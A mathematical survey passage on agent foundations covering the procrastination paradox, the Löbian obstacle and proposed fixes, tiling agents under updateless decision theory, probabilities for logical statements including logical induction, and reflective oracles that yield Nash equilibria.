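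The theories have then proved something false, so they are unsound. They can still be consistent, because the press could always be in the future, and so "someone will press the button" never contradicts anything the agents observe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents this paradox and the Löbian obstacle as two ways in which naive designs fail for agents that are part of their environment and treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of it. The paradox lets an agent put off an important task forever, while the Löbian obstacle prevents it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites of its code.

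*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that reflective oracles permit the same endless delay. Let qₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n must press it if qₙ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. Suppose qₙ were below 1. Then qₙ₊₁ would be below 1 too, because any press that counts towards qₙ₊₁ also counts towards qₙ. Agent n would therefore press the button, making qₙ equal to 1. So every qₙ must equal 1, but this is consistent with no agent ever pressing the button, because each probability only has to agree with the next one and no actual press fixes any of them.

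One commenter on that page finds it hard to take the paradox seriously because no real chain of agents is infinite. The last agent in a finite chain has nobody to leave the task to, so it has to press the button. The reply is that people see at once that waiting forever fails even in an infinite chain, so a formal system that misses this has not captured how they reason.

Another way to avoid the problem is to change the goal so that later presses are worth less. If a press on turn t is worth 0.9^t, pressing immediately is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so A₀ presses. Under the original goal, a press on any turn was worth 1, while never pressing was worth 0. Discounting removes this jump because very late presses are worth almost nothing. But some goals may not fit this pattern. For example, there may be no length of time after which a wonderful civilisation could die out and still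 have been almost as good as one that exists indefinitely.

### Partial repairs and what they cost

Herreshoff's proposal, *Marcello's waterfall*, avoids the Löbian obstacle with an endless sequence of theories, each of which supports trust in the next. Unlike the chain from PA+3, this sequence never runs out. According to the workshop report *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, this full trust leads directly to the procrastination paradox. The agent also has to rewrite itself at every step, because its theory doesn't support trust in an exact copy. A variant called the consistency waterfall avoids the paradox but still requires the rewriting.

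Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets an agent keep the same theory and reduces the length of time for which it trusts its successor. The theory T contains a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that T doesn't specify. For every formula φ, T has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

In the tank example, an agent now acts only if T proves that the tank won't overflow during the next κ steps. Suppose A acts on step t and its successor B takes over on step t + 1. B acts only if T proves that the κ steps from t + 1 onwards are safe. If κ > 0, A can conclude from this that the κ − 1 steps from t + 1 onwards are safe. If A can also prove that step t is safe, it has proved that all κ steps from t onwards are safe. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. So A can approve a successor that uses the same theory, and the chain can continue forever.

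We can check by induction that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. Suppose they are all true when κ is n. Everything T proves is then true when κ is n, so if T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axioms state when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because T can't prove that κ is greater than 0. Because the argument works for every κ, someone outside the system can conclude that the tank never overflows, but the agent itself only proves safety for κ steps.

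The same device prevents procrastination. Suppose the goal is for someone to press the button within κ steps. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, which would require an immediate press, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable.

The workshop report, which calls this design "model polymorphism", describes tasks that are still difficult for agents of these kinds:

- **Imitation.** An agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take an action. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs, so it could save time by doing the same. But model polymorphism lets it trust copies only about later decisions, not the present one.
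- **The notebook.** An agent proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook because its memory is nearly full. A week later, it can conclude from the note that it proved the statement, but for the usual Löbian reason it can't conclude that the statement is true.
- **"AI suicide".** An agent with a strict safety rule may prefer to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will remain safe. Model polymorphism avoids this. The waterfall agents avoid it only by replacing themselves with modified versions.

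A commenter on the report doubts that imitation should be allowed. If a reliable predictor told an agent which action it was about to take, the agent could infer that the action was safe and take it, even if it was harmful. The report now requires the copy to have reached its decision on its own, so that some agent has actually checked the action.

For the notebook, the mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent should act on a statement if it can prove the statement, prove that it is provable, prove that it is provable that it is provable, and so on. The agent doesn't add the statement to its theory, so no contradiction arises. However, this doesn't solve the imitation problem. An agent watching its copy can infer that a proof with some number of these layers exists, but it needs the specific number and can't determine it. The original Löbian obstacle remains for the same reason.

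An agent might also get self-trust from Löb's theorem itself, as two FairBots get cooperation from it. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* tries this with a series of agents that can quit, explode or continue to the next agent. Whether they can trust their successors depends on the order in which they consider the possible consequences of their actions. The trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct statement about the consequence of continuing. The post concludes that such arguments are not a robust basis for Vingean reflection.

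### Is this only a problem for agents that rely on proofs?

Critics have objected that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without proving their reasoning sound, and that software engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for every program. On this view, the Löbian obstacle comes from requiring certainty, and an agent that weighs probabilities would not face it. Stuart Armstrong gave this objection some formal support in 2013 by observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

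One reply is that an agent that modifies itself many times needs each modification to be extremely reliable. An agent that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, will make about 1,000 serious errors on average. To keep the total risk near one in a thousand, it needs an error rate of about one in a trillion per rewrite. Defenders of the research doubt that informal reasoning can give this much confidence, but think formal proofs might. The reply assumes very many rewrites whose errors nobody can correct later, and it doesn't show that the agent must prove its own proof system sound.

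Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that progress in verification and large language models makes it worth requiring a proof for every change a self-modifying program makes to itself. The programmers can then establish that the program keeps a property as it changes itself. If a fixed checker approves every change, the programmers can assume from outside that the checker's theory is sound. The Löbian obstacle returns if the program has to justify replacing the checker with one that uses the same theory.

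Another approach is to explain how probabilistic reasoning gives an agent good reason to trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, begin to do this for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and a design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

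Demski and colleagues prove that agents using either of two versions of updateless decision theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. For this version, they assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as another that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. They find the UDT 1.1 result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every future action, and no version of the agent has to trust a choice that it hasn't already made.

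UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each observation separately, so it can be uncertain about its other choices and fail to coordinate with them. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice. It knows which choice it is making, but forgets the first before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability p to choosing green on the other occasion, green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p). It therefore chooses red whenever p is below 1/3, even though green twice would pay more. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

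The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that such coordination problems are absent. It also assumes that:

- each self-modification fixes exactly one other action and doesn't force further modifications;
- forcing an action is worth the same as taking it without being forced;
- the agent knows that its other choices follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what they will be;
- the agent expects the choice made by that rule to be worth at least as much as the best one it could fix now.

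Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result depends heavily on the last assumption. Without it, an agent might expect a value of 9 from committing to an action now and only 8 from leaving the choice to its future self, and so commit now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say this almost violates Vinge's principle, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

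The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probability calculations. Ordinary probability theory gives no method for assigning these when computing power is limited. Demski and colleagues want to use *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. But UDT evaluates policies using the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would allow a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

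## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

An agent that has to judge its own future reasoning needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't finished. People often assign such probabilities. For example, someone who knows how to compute π may still think there is a 10% chance that its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the answer to every calculation.

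### Coherence and logical omniscience

Let P give each sentence of arithmetic a number between 0 and 1. P is *coherent* if it comes from a probability distribution over all the complete, consistent extensions of PA. Each such extension contains PA and settles every sentence as true or false, and P(φ) is the probability that a randomly drawn extension makes φ true. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this:

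- P(φ) = 1 if PA proves φ.
- P(φ) = 0 if PA disproves φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The first condition requires *logical omniscience*, or certainty about every consequence of the axioms, however long its proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a theorem, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

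No program computes a coherent P, by another diagonal argument. If one did, we could write a program that computes P("this program outputs 1") to within 1/4, outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. This program stops, so PA proves what it outputs, and P must assign probability 1 to that output. The estimate is therefore above 1/2 exactly when the program outputs 1, which contradicts the rule that it outputs 0 when the estimate is above 1/2.

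However, a halting oracle is enough. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits Abram Demski with proposing a coherent assignment in 2012. The procedure starts with the axioms of PA and draws sentences at random, giving every sentence a positive chance on each draw. It keeps a sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discards it. P(φ) is the probability that φ is ever kept. A halting oracle can check consistency, so this P is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it in the limit.

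### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic can't define its own truth. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz asked whether a system could instead assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. They added a symbol for the probability function P to the language and looked for a coherent P that assigns correct probabilities to sentences about itself.

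It is too strong to require that the system give probability 1 to the sentence "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, though this is the obvious requirement, because the usual diagonal technique produces a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

- If P(G) = 1, the system is certain that P(G) = 1. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
- If P(G) < 1, the system is certain that P(G) < 1. This is what G states, so P(G) = 1.

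Both cases are contradictory. The *probabilistic reflection principle* avoids the contradiction by using strict inequalities: for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system now knows each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. The case P(G) < 1 still fails, because the system would be certain that P(G) < b for some number b between P(G) and 1. But the case P(G) = 1 is now possible, because the system is certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but need not be certain that it equals 1. So P(G) = 1, and the system is certain that P(G) falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than any fraction it can write down. Seen from outside the system, that belief is wrong, but the system needs this tiny error to be consistent.

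The system assigns a probability of exactly 0.3 to the sentence "my probability is below 0.3". It assigns probability 1 to this value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and probability 0.3 to it being slightly below 0.3. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

To prove that such a P exists, let f(P) be the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of every true strict inequality about P. This set has three properties:

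1. It is never empty. Interpret the new symbol as P itself, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true.
2. The average of any two members is also a member.
3. It has no sudden breaks. Suppose assignments P₁, P₂, ... approach P, and each f(Pₙ) contains some Qₙ, where Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for every large enough n, so Qₙ is certain of this inequality from then on, and so is Q. Therefore f(P) contains Q.

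Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also proves that Nash equilibria exist, then shows that some P is a member of f(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle. The third step fails for the original requirement because every Pₙ(φ) can be slightly above b while their limit is exactly b.

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding P, and no program can compute P, because no coherent assignment is computable. But a machine with a halting oracle can again compute a suitable P. Any violation of coherence or of the reflection principle can be detected from sufficiently accurate approximations to the probabilities. By compactness, if no suitable P has its first few probabilities in certain ranges, a search can confirm this after finitely many steps. The machine can therefore keep halving the range for each sentence's probability, always choosing a half that still contains a solution.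 So some of these self-describing systems are limit-computable.

The principle has limits as a basis for self-trust. A system that satisfies it cannot be certain of the principle as a general statement, because that would lead to a contradiction. The principle also doesn't stop an agent from choosing an action that pays less on average. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. One action pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth $9 on average. Another always pays $5. An agent that is certain it will take the second action gives the first probability 0, and the principle doesn't restrict what the agent believes would follow from an action with probability 0. The agent may consistently believe that G would be true if it took the first action, so it values that action at nothing and takes the $5.

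Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues instead that self-knowledge should involve a separate truth predicate. In her version, if it is true that P(φ) is at least α, then the system is certain that P(φ) is at least α. Her theory of truth follows Saul Kripke's, in which paradoxical sentences can be neither true nor false, so the principle need not apply to them.

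### The Gaifman condition

A coherent reasoner can be certain of every instance of a general claim and still doubt the claim. For each number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, provided that PA is consistent. A coherent P therefore gives each of these statements probability 1. But PA doesn't prove that *no* number encodes such a proof, so P may give the general statement a probability of only 1/2. The *Gaifman condition* rules this out:

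P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ... and ψ(n)).

The condition matters for learning from examples. Suppose P gives a general claim a probability of 0.1. If the condition holds, the probability that the first n instances are all true falls towards 0.1 as n grows. Once it has fallen to 0.11, a reasoner who has checked those instances and found them true has a confidence of 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, in the general claim. This confidence tends to 100% as the reasoner checks more instances. If the probability of the instances instead levelled off at 0.2, the reasoner's confidence would never exceed 50%.

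This kind of learning also requires that the general claim start with a positive probability. In 2013, Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther constructed a distribution that meets both requirements. They consider worlds in which every object has a name. For each sentence that is true in at least one such world, they pick one of the worlds where it is true, and they give the chosen worlds positive weights that add up to 1. P(φ) is the total weight of the chosen worlds where φ is true. Each of these sentences has a positive probability because the world picked for it counts towards the total. The Gaifman condition holds because, when every object has a name, a general claim is true exactly when all its named instances are.

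The construction is very far from computable. A coherent P that satisfies the Gaifman condition assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. It assigns the correct probability to every statement that a program can check. A general claim about such statements then gets 1 if all its instances are true and 0 if any is false, and the same reasoning extends to each higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. P is therefore an oracle for all arithmetical truth, which by Tarski's theorem lies above every level of that hierarchy.

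*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a broad class of spaces, every computable finitely additive probability measure is also countably additive, and concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for bounded agents. This doesn't guarantee that computable reasoners satisfy the Gaifman condition, because countable additivity over the extensions of PA doesn't imply it. The doubtful reasoner above can be countably additive and still give half the weight to extensions that contain the false sentence "PA is inconsistent".

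### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

A reasoner might aim for only the simplest part of the Gaifman condition, becoming certain of every true Π₁ statement. (Goldbach's conjecture is a Π₁ statement.) At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that a program that achieves this must go wrong on some Π₂ statements, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that ...". According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the program gives some short, true Π₂ statements "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities".

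To state a version of the theorem exactly, suppose that a program computes a rational probability Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ and every stage n, and that these probabilities converge to a limit P(φ). Suppose also that

1. P(φ) = 1 for every true Π₁ statement φ, and
2. if P(ψ) = 1 and PA proves that ψ contradicts φ, then P(φ) = 0.

Then P gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statement.

The proof uses a sentence S about the program's own probabilities. By the diagonal technique, we can choose S so that PA proves it equivalent to

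"for every m ≥ 1 there is a stage n > m at which Pₙ(S) < 1/m".

Suppose S is false. Then there is some m, say 50, such that Pₙ(S) is at least 1/50 at every stage after the 50th. This is a true Π₁ statement, so P gives it probability 1, and since it contradicts S, P(S) = 0. But probabilities that never fall below 1/50 after stage 50 can't converge to 0, so S must be true. Therefore, for every m, the program's probability for S drops below 1/m at some stage after m. Since the probabilities converge, their limit is 0, even though S is true.

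The second assumption is much weaker than coherence. With full coherence, no program can meet the first assumption. If one could, a machine with a halting oracle could compute the limit P, calculate P("this machine outputs 1") to within 1/4, and output the opposite of the more probable answer, like the earlier program without an oracle. PA together with some true Π₁ statements proves what this machine outputs, because those statements supply the oracle's "runs forever" answers. A coherent P that gives probability 1 to all true Π₁ statements would therefore give probability 1 to the machine's actual output, but the machine would then output the opposite, which is a contradiction.

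With a stronger oracle, the same problem arises one level higher. If the program can consult a halting oracle at every stage and becomes certain of all true Π₂ statements, the same proof gives a true Π₃ statement that the program comes to disbelieve. The table shows what each ideal requires.

| The final probabilities are | Oracle required |
|---|---|
| coherent | level 1 is enough, and no program will do |
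| coherent and obey the reflection principle | level 1 is enough, and no program will do |
| coherent and certain of every true Π₁ statement | level 2 is enough, and level 1 is not |
| coherent and obey the Gaifman condition for all of arithmetic | no level is enough |

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from Sawin and Demski's theorem that no program can approach beliefs that are weakly coherent, satisfy the Gaifman condition and are *non-dogmatic*, meaning that only a proof or disproof can justify complete certainty. Anyone designing a computable reasoner must therefore give up at least one of these properties, and the later work drops the Gaifman condition.

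### Why updating on theorems can fail

Specifying a coherent limit leaves largely open how a reasoner should reach it. The most natural method is to start with probabilities that respect only simple logical rules and apply Bayes' rule whenever somebody proves a theorem. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to present can manipulate this reasoner's beliefs, even though every theorem is true.

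For example, suppose A and B are independent and each have probability 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 and that of B rises to 2/3. Proofs that A implies ten independent statements like B lower A's probability to 1/1,025. The manipulator can raise it again by proving that other statements imply A, so the reasoner's probabilities may never settle. Demski gives a milder real-life example: someone becomes less confident in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox.

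Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that can't be manipulated like this. Eisenstat draws sentences at random, as in Demski's 2012 construction, but requires only that each new sentence be consistent with the earlier ones by simple propositional rules. He also treats the draws as the things the reasoner will learn, in order. On every draw, a sentence that is still consistent with the earlier ones has some fixed minimum chance of coming next. Its probability can never fall below that minimum, whatever theorems the reasoner sees, and the same is true of its negation. The probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution.

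### Logical induction

Eisenstat's prior prevents one kind of failure, but a good reasoner should also notice mathematical patterns before anyone proves them. *Logical induction* is a market-based test for this. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems, for example all those with PA proofs of at most n symbols by day n.

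A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling shares each day, based on the prices so far. It may sell shares it doesn't own. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings could grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount, where "possible" covers every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. If the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day after the proof appears, so it exploits the market. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that works in polynomial time can exploit its prices. (Polynomial time means that the trader's daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.)

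Classical arguments for coherence also use bets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that a rational person's probabilities should not allow anyone to construct a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee the person a loss. But a bookmaker who knows even one theorem that the person doesn't can construct a Dutch book. In logical induction, the bookmakers are limited to those with bounded computing power, which makes the standard achievable.

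Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the logical induction criterion. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. No efficient trader can exploit the market at these prices, because the large trader would then profit too.

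Such prices exist because the amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could profit at every price on the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other. But a continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, and at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it makes no trade. As with the reflection principle, a small imprecision about the reasoner's own probabilities removes the paradox.

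Most of the guarantees follow from one argument, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also presents. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method can identify, a trader could use that method to exploit them.

Each sentence's price converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it at a low price and sell it at a higher one. The limiting prices are coherent.

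A logical inductor can learn to trust a pattern before each case is proved. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though PA can't prove this in general. For every large enough n, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. If it kept pricing a $1 bet on such claims below 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

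**Statistical patterns and calibration.** If no efficient method can predict certain far-out digits of π, the inductor learns to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7. Suppose the inductor keeps pricing statements that PA can prove or disprove near 80%. If the proportion of those statements that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The guarantee needs this condition because the proportion can fail to converge even when every price is right. For example, suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides every statement in a block. A price of 50% is right for each statement, but the proportion that are true swings up and down forever. On such a sequence, the inductor's average error is guaranteed to vanish only if the inductor can learn how earlier statements turned out before it prices the next.

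**Self-trust.** A logical inductor learns its current prices to within a small error. It also learns to treat its later prices as more accurate. Roughly, its price today for a statement, conditional on tomorrow's price being above 70%, is at least about 70%. This is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle prevents in agents that rely on proof.

### What logical induction gives up

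The consistency of PA illustrates why Sawin and Demski's theorem does not apply to a logical inductor. The inductor learns to give a high probability to "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most n symbols" for each large n. But PA neither proves nor disproves its own consistency, and the inductor is non-dogmatic, so its probability that PA is consistent, a true Π₁ statement, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, however many instances it confirms.

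Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from such a reasoner. Their algorithm has twelve of them. It doesn't satisfy the Gaifman condition, is too inefficient to use, and can't direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. They consider it unclear whether the algorithm has the remaining two properties. One is giving sensible answers about what would follow from a false mathematical statement, which an agent needs when it considers actions it won't take. The other is allowing old evidence to properly support a newly invented theory.

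A more basic objection is that the guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days. A reasoner could name absurd prices for a billion days and still meet the criterion. The learning guarantees ensure that the prices become accurate after some day N, but put no useful limit on N. The result therefore shows what computation can eventually achieve, but gives no reason to trust the prices on any particular day.

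*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) shows a stronger form of calibration for a predictor with more computing power. The best predictor with a reflective oracle is calibrated on every sequence of bits. Suppose it gives a 70% chance of a 1 on a set of occasions that someone can pick out from its forecasts and the past bits, but 80% of the bits on those occasions are 1s. A rival that copies the predictor but forecasts 80% on those occasions would have about 0.037 bits less loss on each, on average. If the predictor's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most 30 bits, the bias can last for only about 800 such occasions.

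This argument works only if the predictor's class of hypotheses includes rivals built from its own forecasts, which a reflective oracle makes possible. The predictor also has an easier task than a logical inductor. It receives each bit before forecasting the next, while the inductor may have to assign probabilities to thousands of statements before it receives a proof of the first.

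## Reflective oracles and how they avoid contradiction

The calibrated predictor at the end of the last section needs an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle. The diagonal argument shows that no halting oracle can do this, but the argument assumes the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues dropped this assumption and defined the *reflective oracle*, which may answer at random in borderline cases.

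### Questions about probabilities

The machines in this setting can toss coins and can call the oracle. A question consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Suppose that M, when it runs with the oracle, is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such question,

- it answers "above" whenever M outputs 1 with probability greater than p,
- it answers "below" whenever M outputs 1 with probability less than p, and
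- it gives either answer, with any probabilities, when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

Calls to the oracle are independent, so a machine that makes the same query twice may get different answers. We can therefore describe an oracle completely by listing, for each query, the probability r that it returns "above".

Let L be a machine that queries the oracle on whether L itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. L outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". If r is the probability that the oracle answers "above", then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were less than 1/2, L would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer "above" every time and r would be 1, a contradiction. If r were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "below" every time and r would be 0, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer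 "above" with probability exactly 1/2. This is consistent because L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

Other machines that ask about themselves with the threshold 1/2 lead to other values of r.

| What the machine does | Values of r that fit the definition |
|---|---|
| Asks once and outputs the opposite | 1/2 |
| Asks once and outputs 1 for "above", 0 for "below" | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
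| Asks twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are "above" | about 0.707 |

In the last row, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r², which equals 1/2 when r is 1/√2. The middle row shows that the definition can allow several answers, so there are many reflective oracles.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

For a single question, the proof needs only continuity. Suppose a machine consults the oracle only about itself, always with the threshold p, and makes a limited number of calls. Let f(r) be the probability that it outputs 1 when the oracle answers "above" with probability r. If f(1) is at least p, then r = 1 fits the definition. If f(0) is at most p, then r = 0 fits. Otherwise f(0) is above p and f(1) is below p, so because f is continuous, it equals p at some r in between, and that r fits.

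A full reflective oracle has to fit infinitely many questions at once, because machines can ask about machines that ask about other machines. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also gave the probabilistic reflection principle of the last section. A candidate solution consists of two lists. One list gives r for every question. The other gives a number v for every machine in every possible state of its computation, intended as the probability that the machine will output 1. Each candidate leads to a set of revised candidates by two rules:

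1. The revised r for M and p is 1 if v(M) is above p, 0 if v(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. The revised v comes from one step of the computation. If the machine stops with output 1 or 0, v is that output. (Any other output leaves v free.) After an ordinary step, v is the old value for the next state. After a coin toss or an oracle call, v is the weighted average of the old values for the two possible next states.

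The possible revisions of any candidate form a non-empty convex set. The map from candidates to their revisions has a closed graph, because a v that is strictly above p stays above p under small enough changes. By Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is one of its own revisions. Its v values match the machines' behaviour step by step, so v(M) is the true probability for every machine that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, and its r values describe a reflective oracle.

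This proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof for any finite set of questions whose machines call the oracle only on questions in the set and make a limited number of calls. They turn the questions into a game, and any Nash equilibrium supplies the answers. For L, the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the main player gets 1 if a second player, the copy, chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. A third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the copy, with payoffs that make the copy choose 1 as often as the main player in equilibrium. If the main player always chose 1, so would the copy, and the main player would get nothing. If the main player always chose 0, so would the copy, and the main player could get 1 by switching. So the main player must randomise, which is a best response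 only if the copy chooses 1 half the time, and r is therefore 1/2. For n questions and at most B calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

### An agent that makes one oracle call

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows *causal decision theory*, which values an action by what it would cause. As in Slepnev's model, the world is a program that contains the agent's program. But for each action, this agent has a version of the world program in which that action replaces the agent's output. It therefore avoids spurious counterfactuals, since it does not search for proofs about its own choice.

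Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes down, but does not run, a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)/2,

which here is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. Adding 1 and halving keeps the result between 0 and 1 and puts a tie at 1/2. The agent then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is "above" and action 0 if the answer is "below". Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the oracle answers "below", and the agent takes the $20.

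If the world involves chance, E runs both versions of the world and uses the resulting utilities. Its overall probability of outputting 1 then depends on the difference in expected utility, so the agent can find the better action by asking the same question. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

When two actions have the same expected utility, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are best. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, an agent that only estimated the two values more and more accurately could not deal with exact ties. AIXI has the same difficulty.

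The agent always finishes because it makes a single call to the oracle. It could not instead simulate the world many times and average the results, because two agents that did so would simulate each other forever.

### Why several such agents play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose several of these agents share a world, and each has two actions. Agent i's machine Eᵢ runs the world with each of i's actions in turn and leaves the other agents' programs in place. Those programs contain the code of machines that refer back to agent i, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. No agent runs forever, since each just calls the oracle once.

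Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to the agents' questions fit the definition of a reflective oracle. In an equilibrium, players give positive probability only to their best actions. With two actions, this means that

- sᵢ = 1 if action 1 has the higher expected utility,
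- sᵢ = 0 if action 0 has the higher expected utility, and
- sᵢ can be anything if the two are equal.

Agent i takes action 1 exactly when the oracle answers "above", so sᵢ equals the oracle's r for agent i's question. The definition of a reflective oracle puts the same three conditions on r.

In matching pennies, the oracle therefore has to answer both players' questions with fair coin tosses. The players' programs don't toss coins themselves. Each player can know the other's probabilities without knowing the other's choice, which depends on an answer the oracle hasn't given yet.

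Fallenstein and colleagues compare this result to an idea of James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who require an action to remain best after the agent takes into account that it is choosing it. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, tossing a coin passes this test, but choosing heads fails because it is evidence that the opponent will choose whatever beats heads.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

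Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with a fixed table of payoffs corresponds to some reflective oracle. The construction uses the equilibrium probabilities as the oracle's answers to the agents' questions. By the theorem, these answers fit the definition. A stronger form of the existence proof then fills in the answers to all other questions without changing the ones already set.

For example, suppose A and B each claim either $8 or $2 from a pot of $10. Each gets what they claim, unless both claim $8, in which case neither gets anything. The game has three equilibria.

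| Chance that A claims $8 | Chance that B claims $8 | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $8 | $2 |
| 0 | 1 | $2 | $8 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | $2 | $2 |

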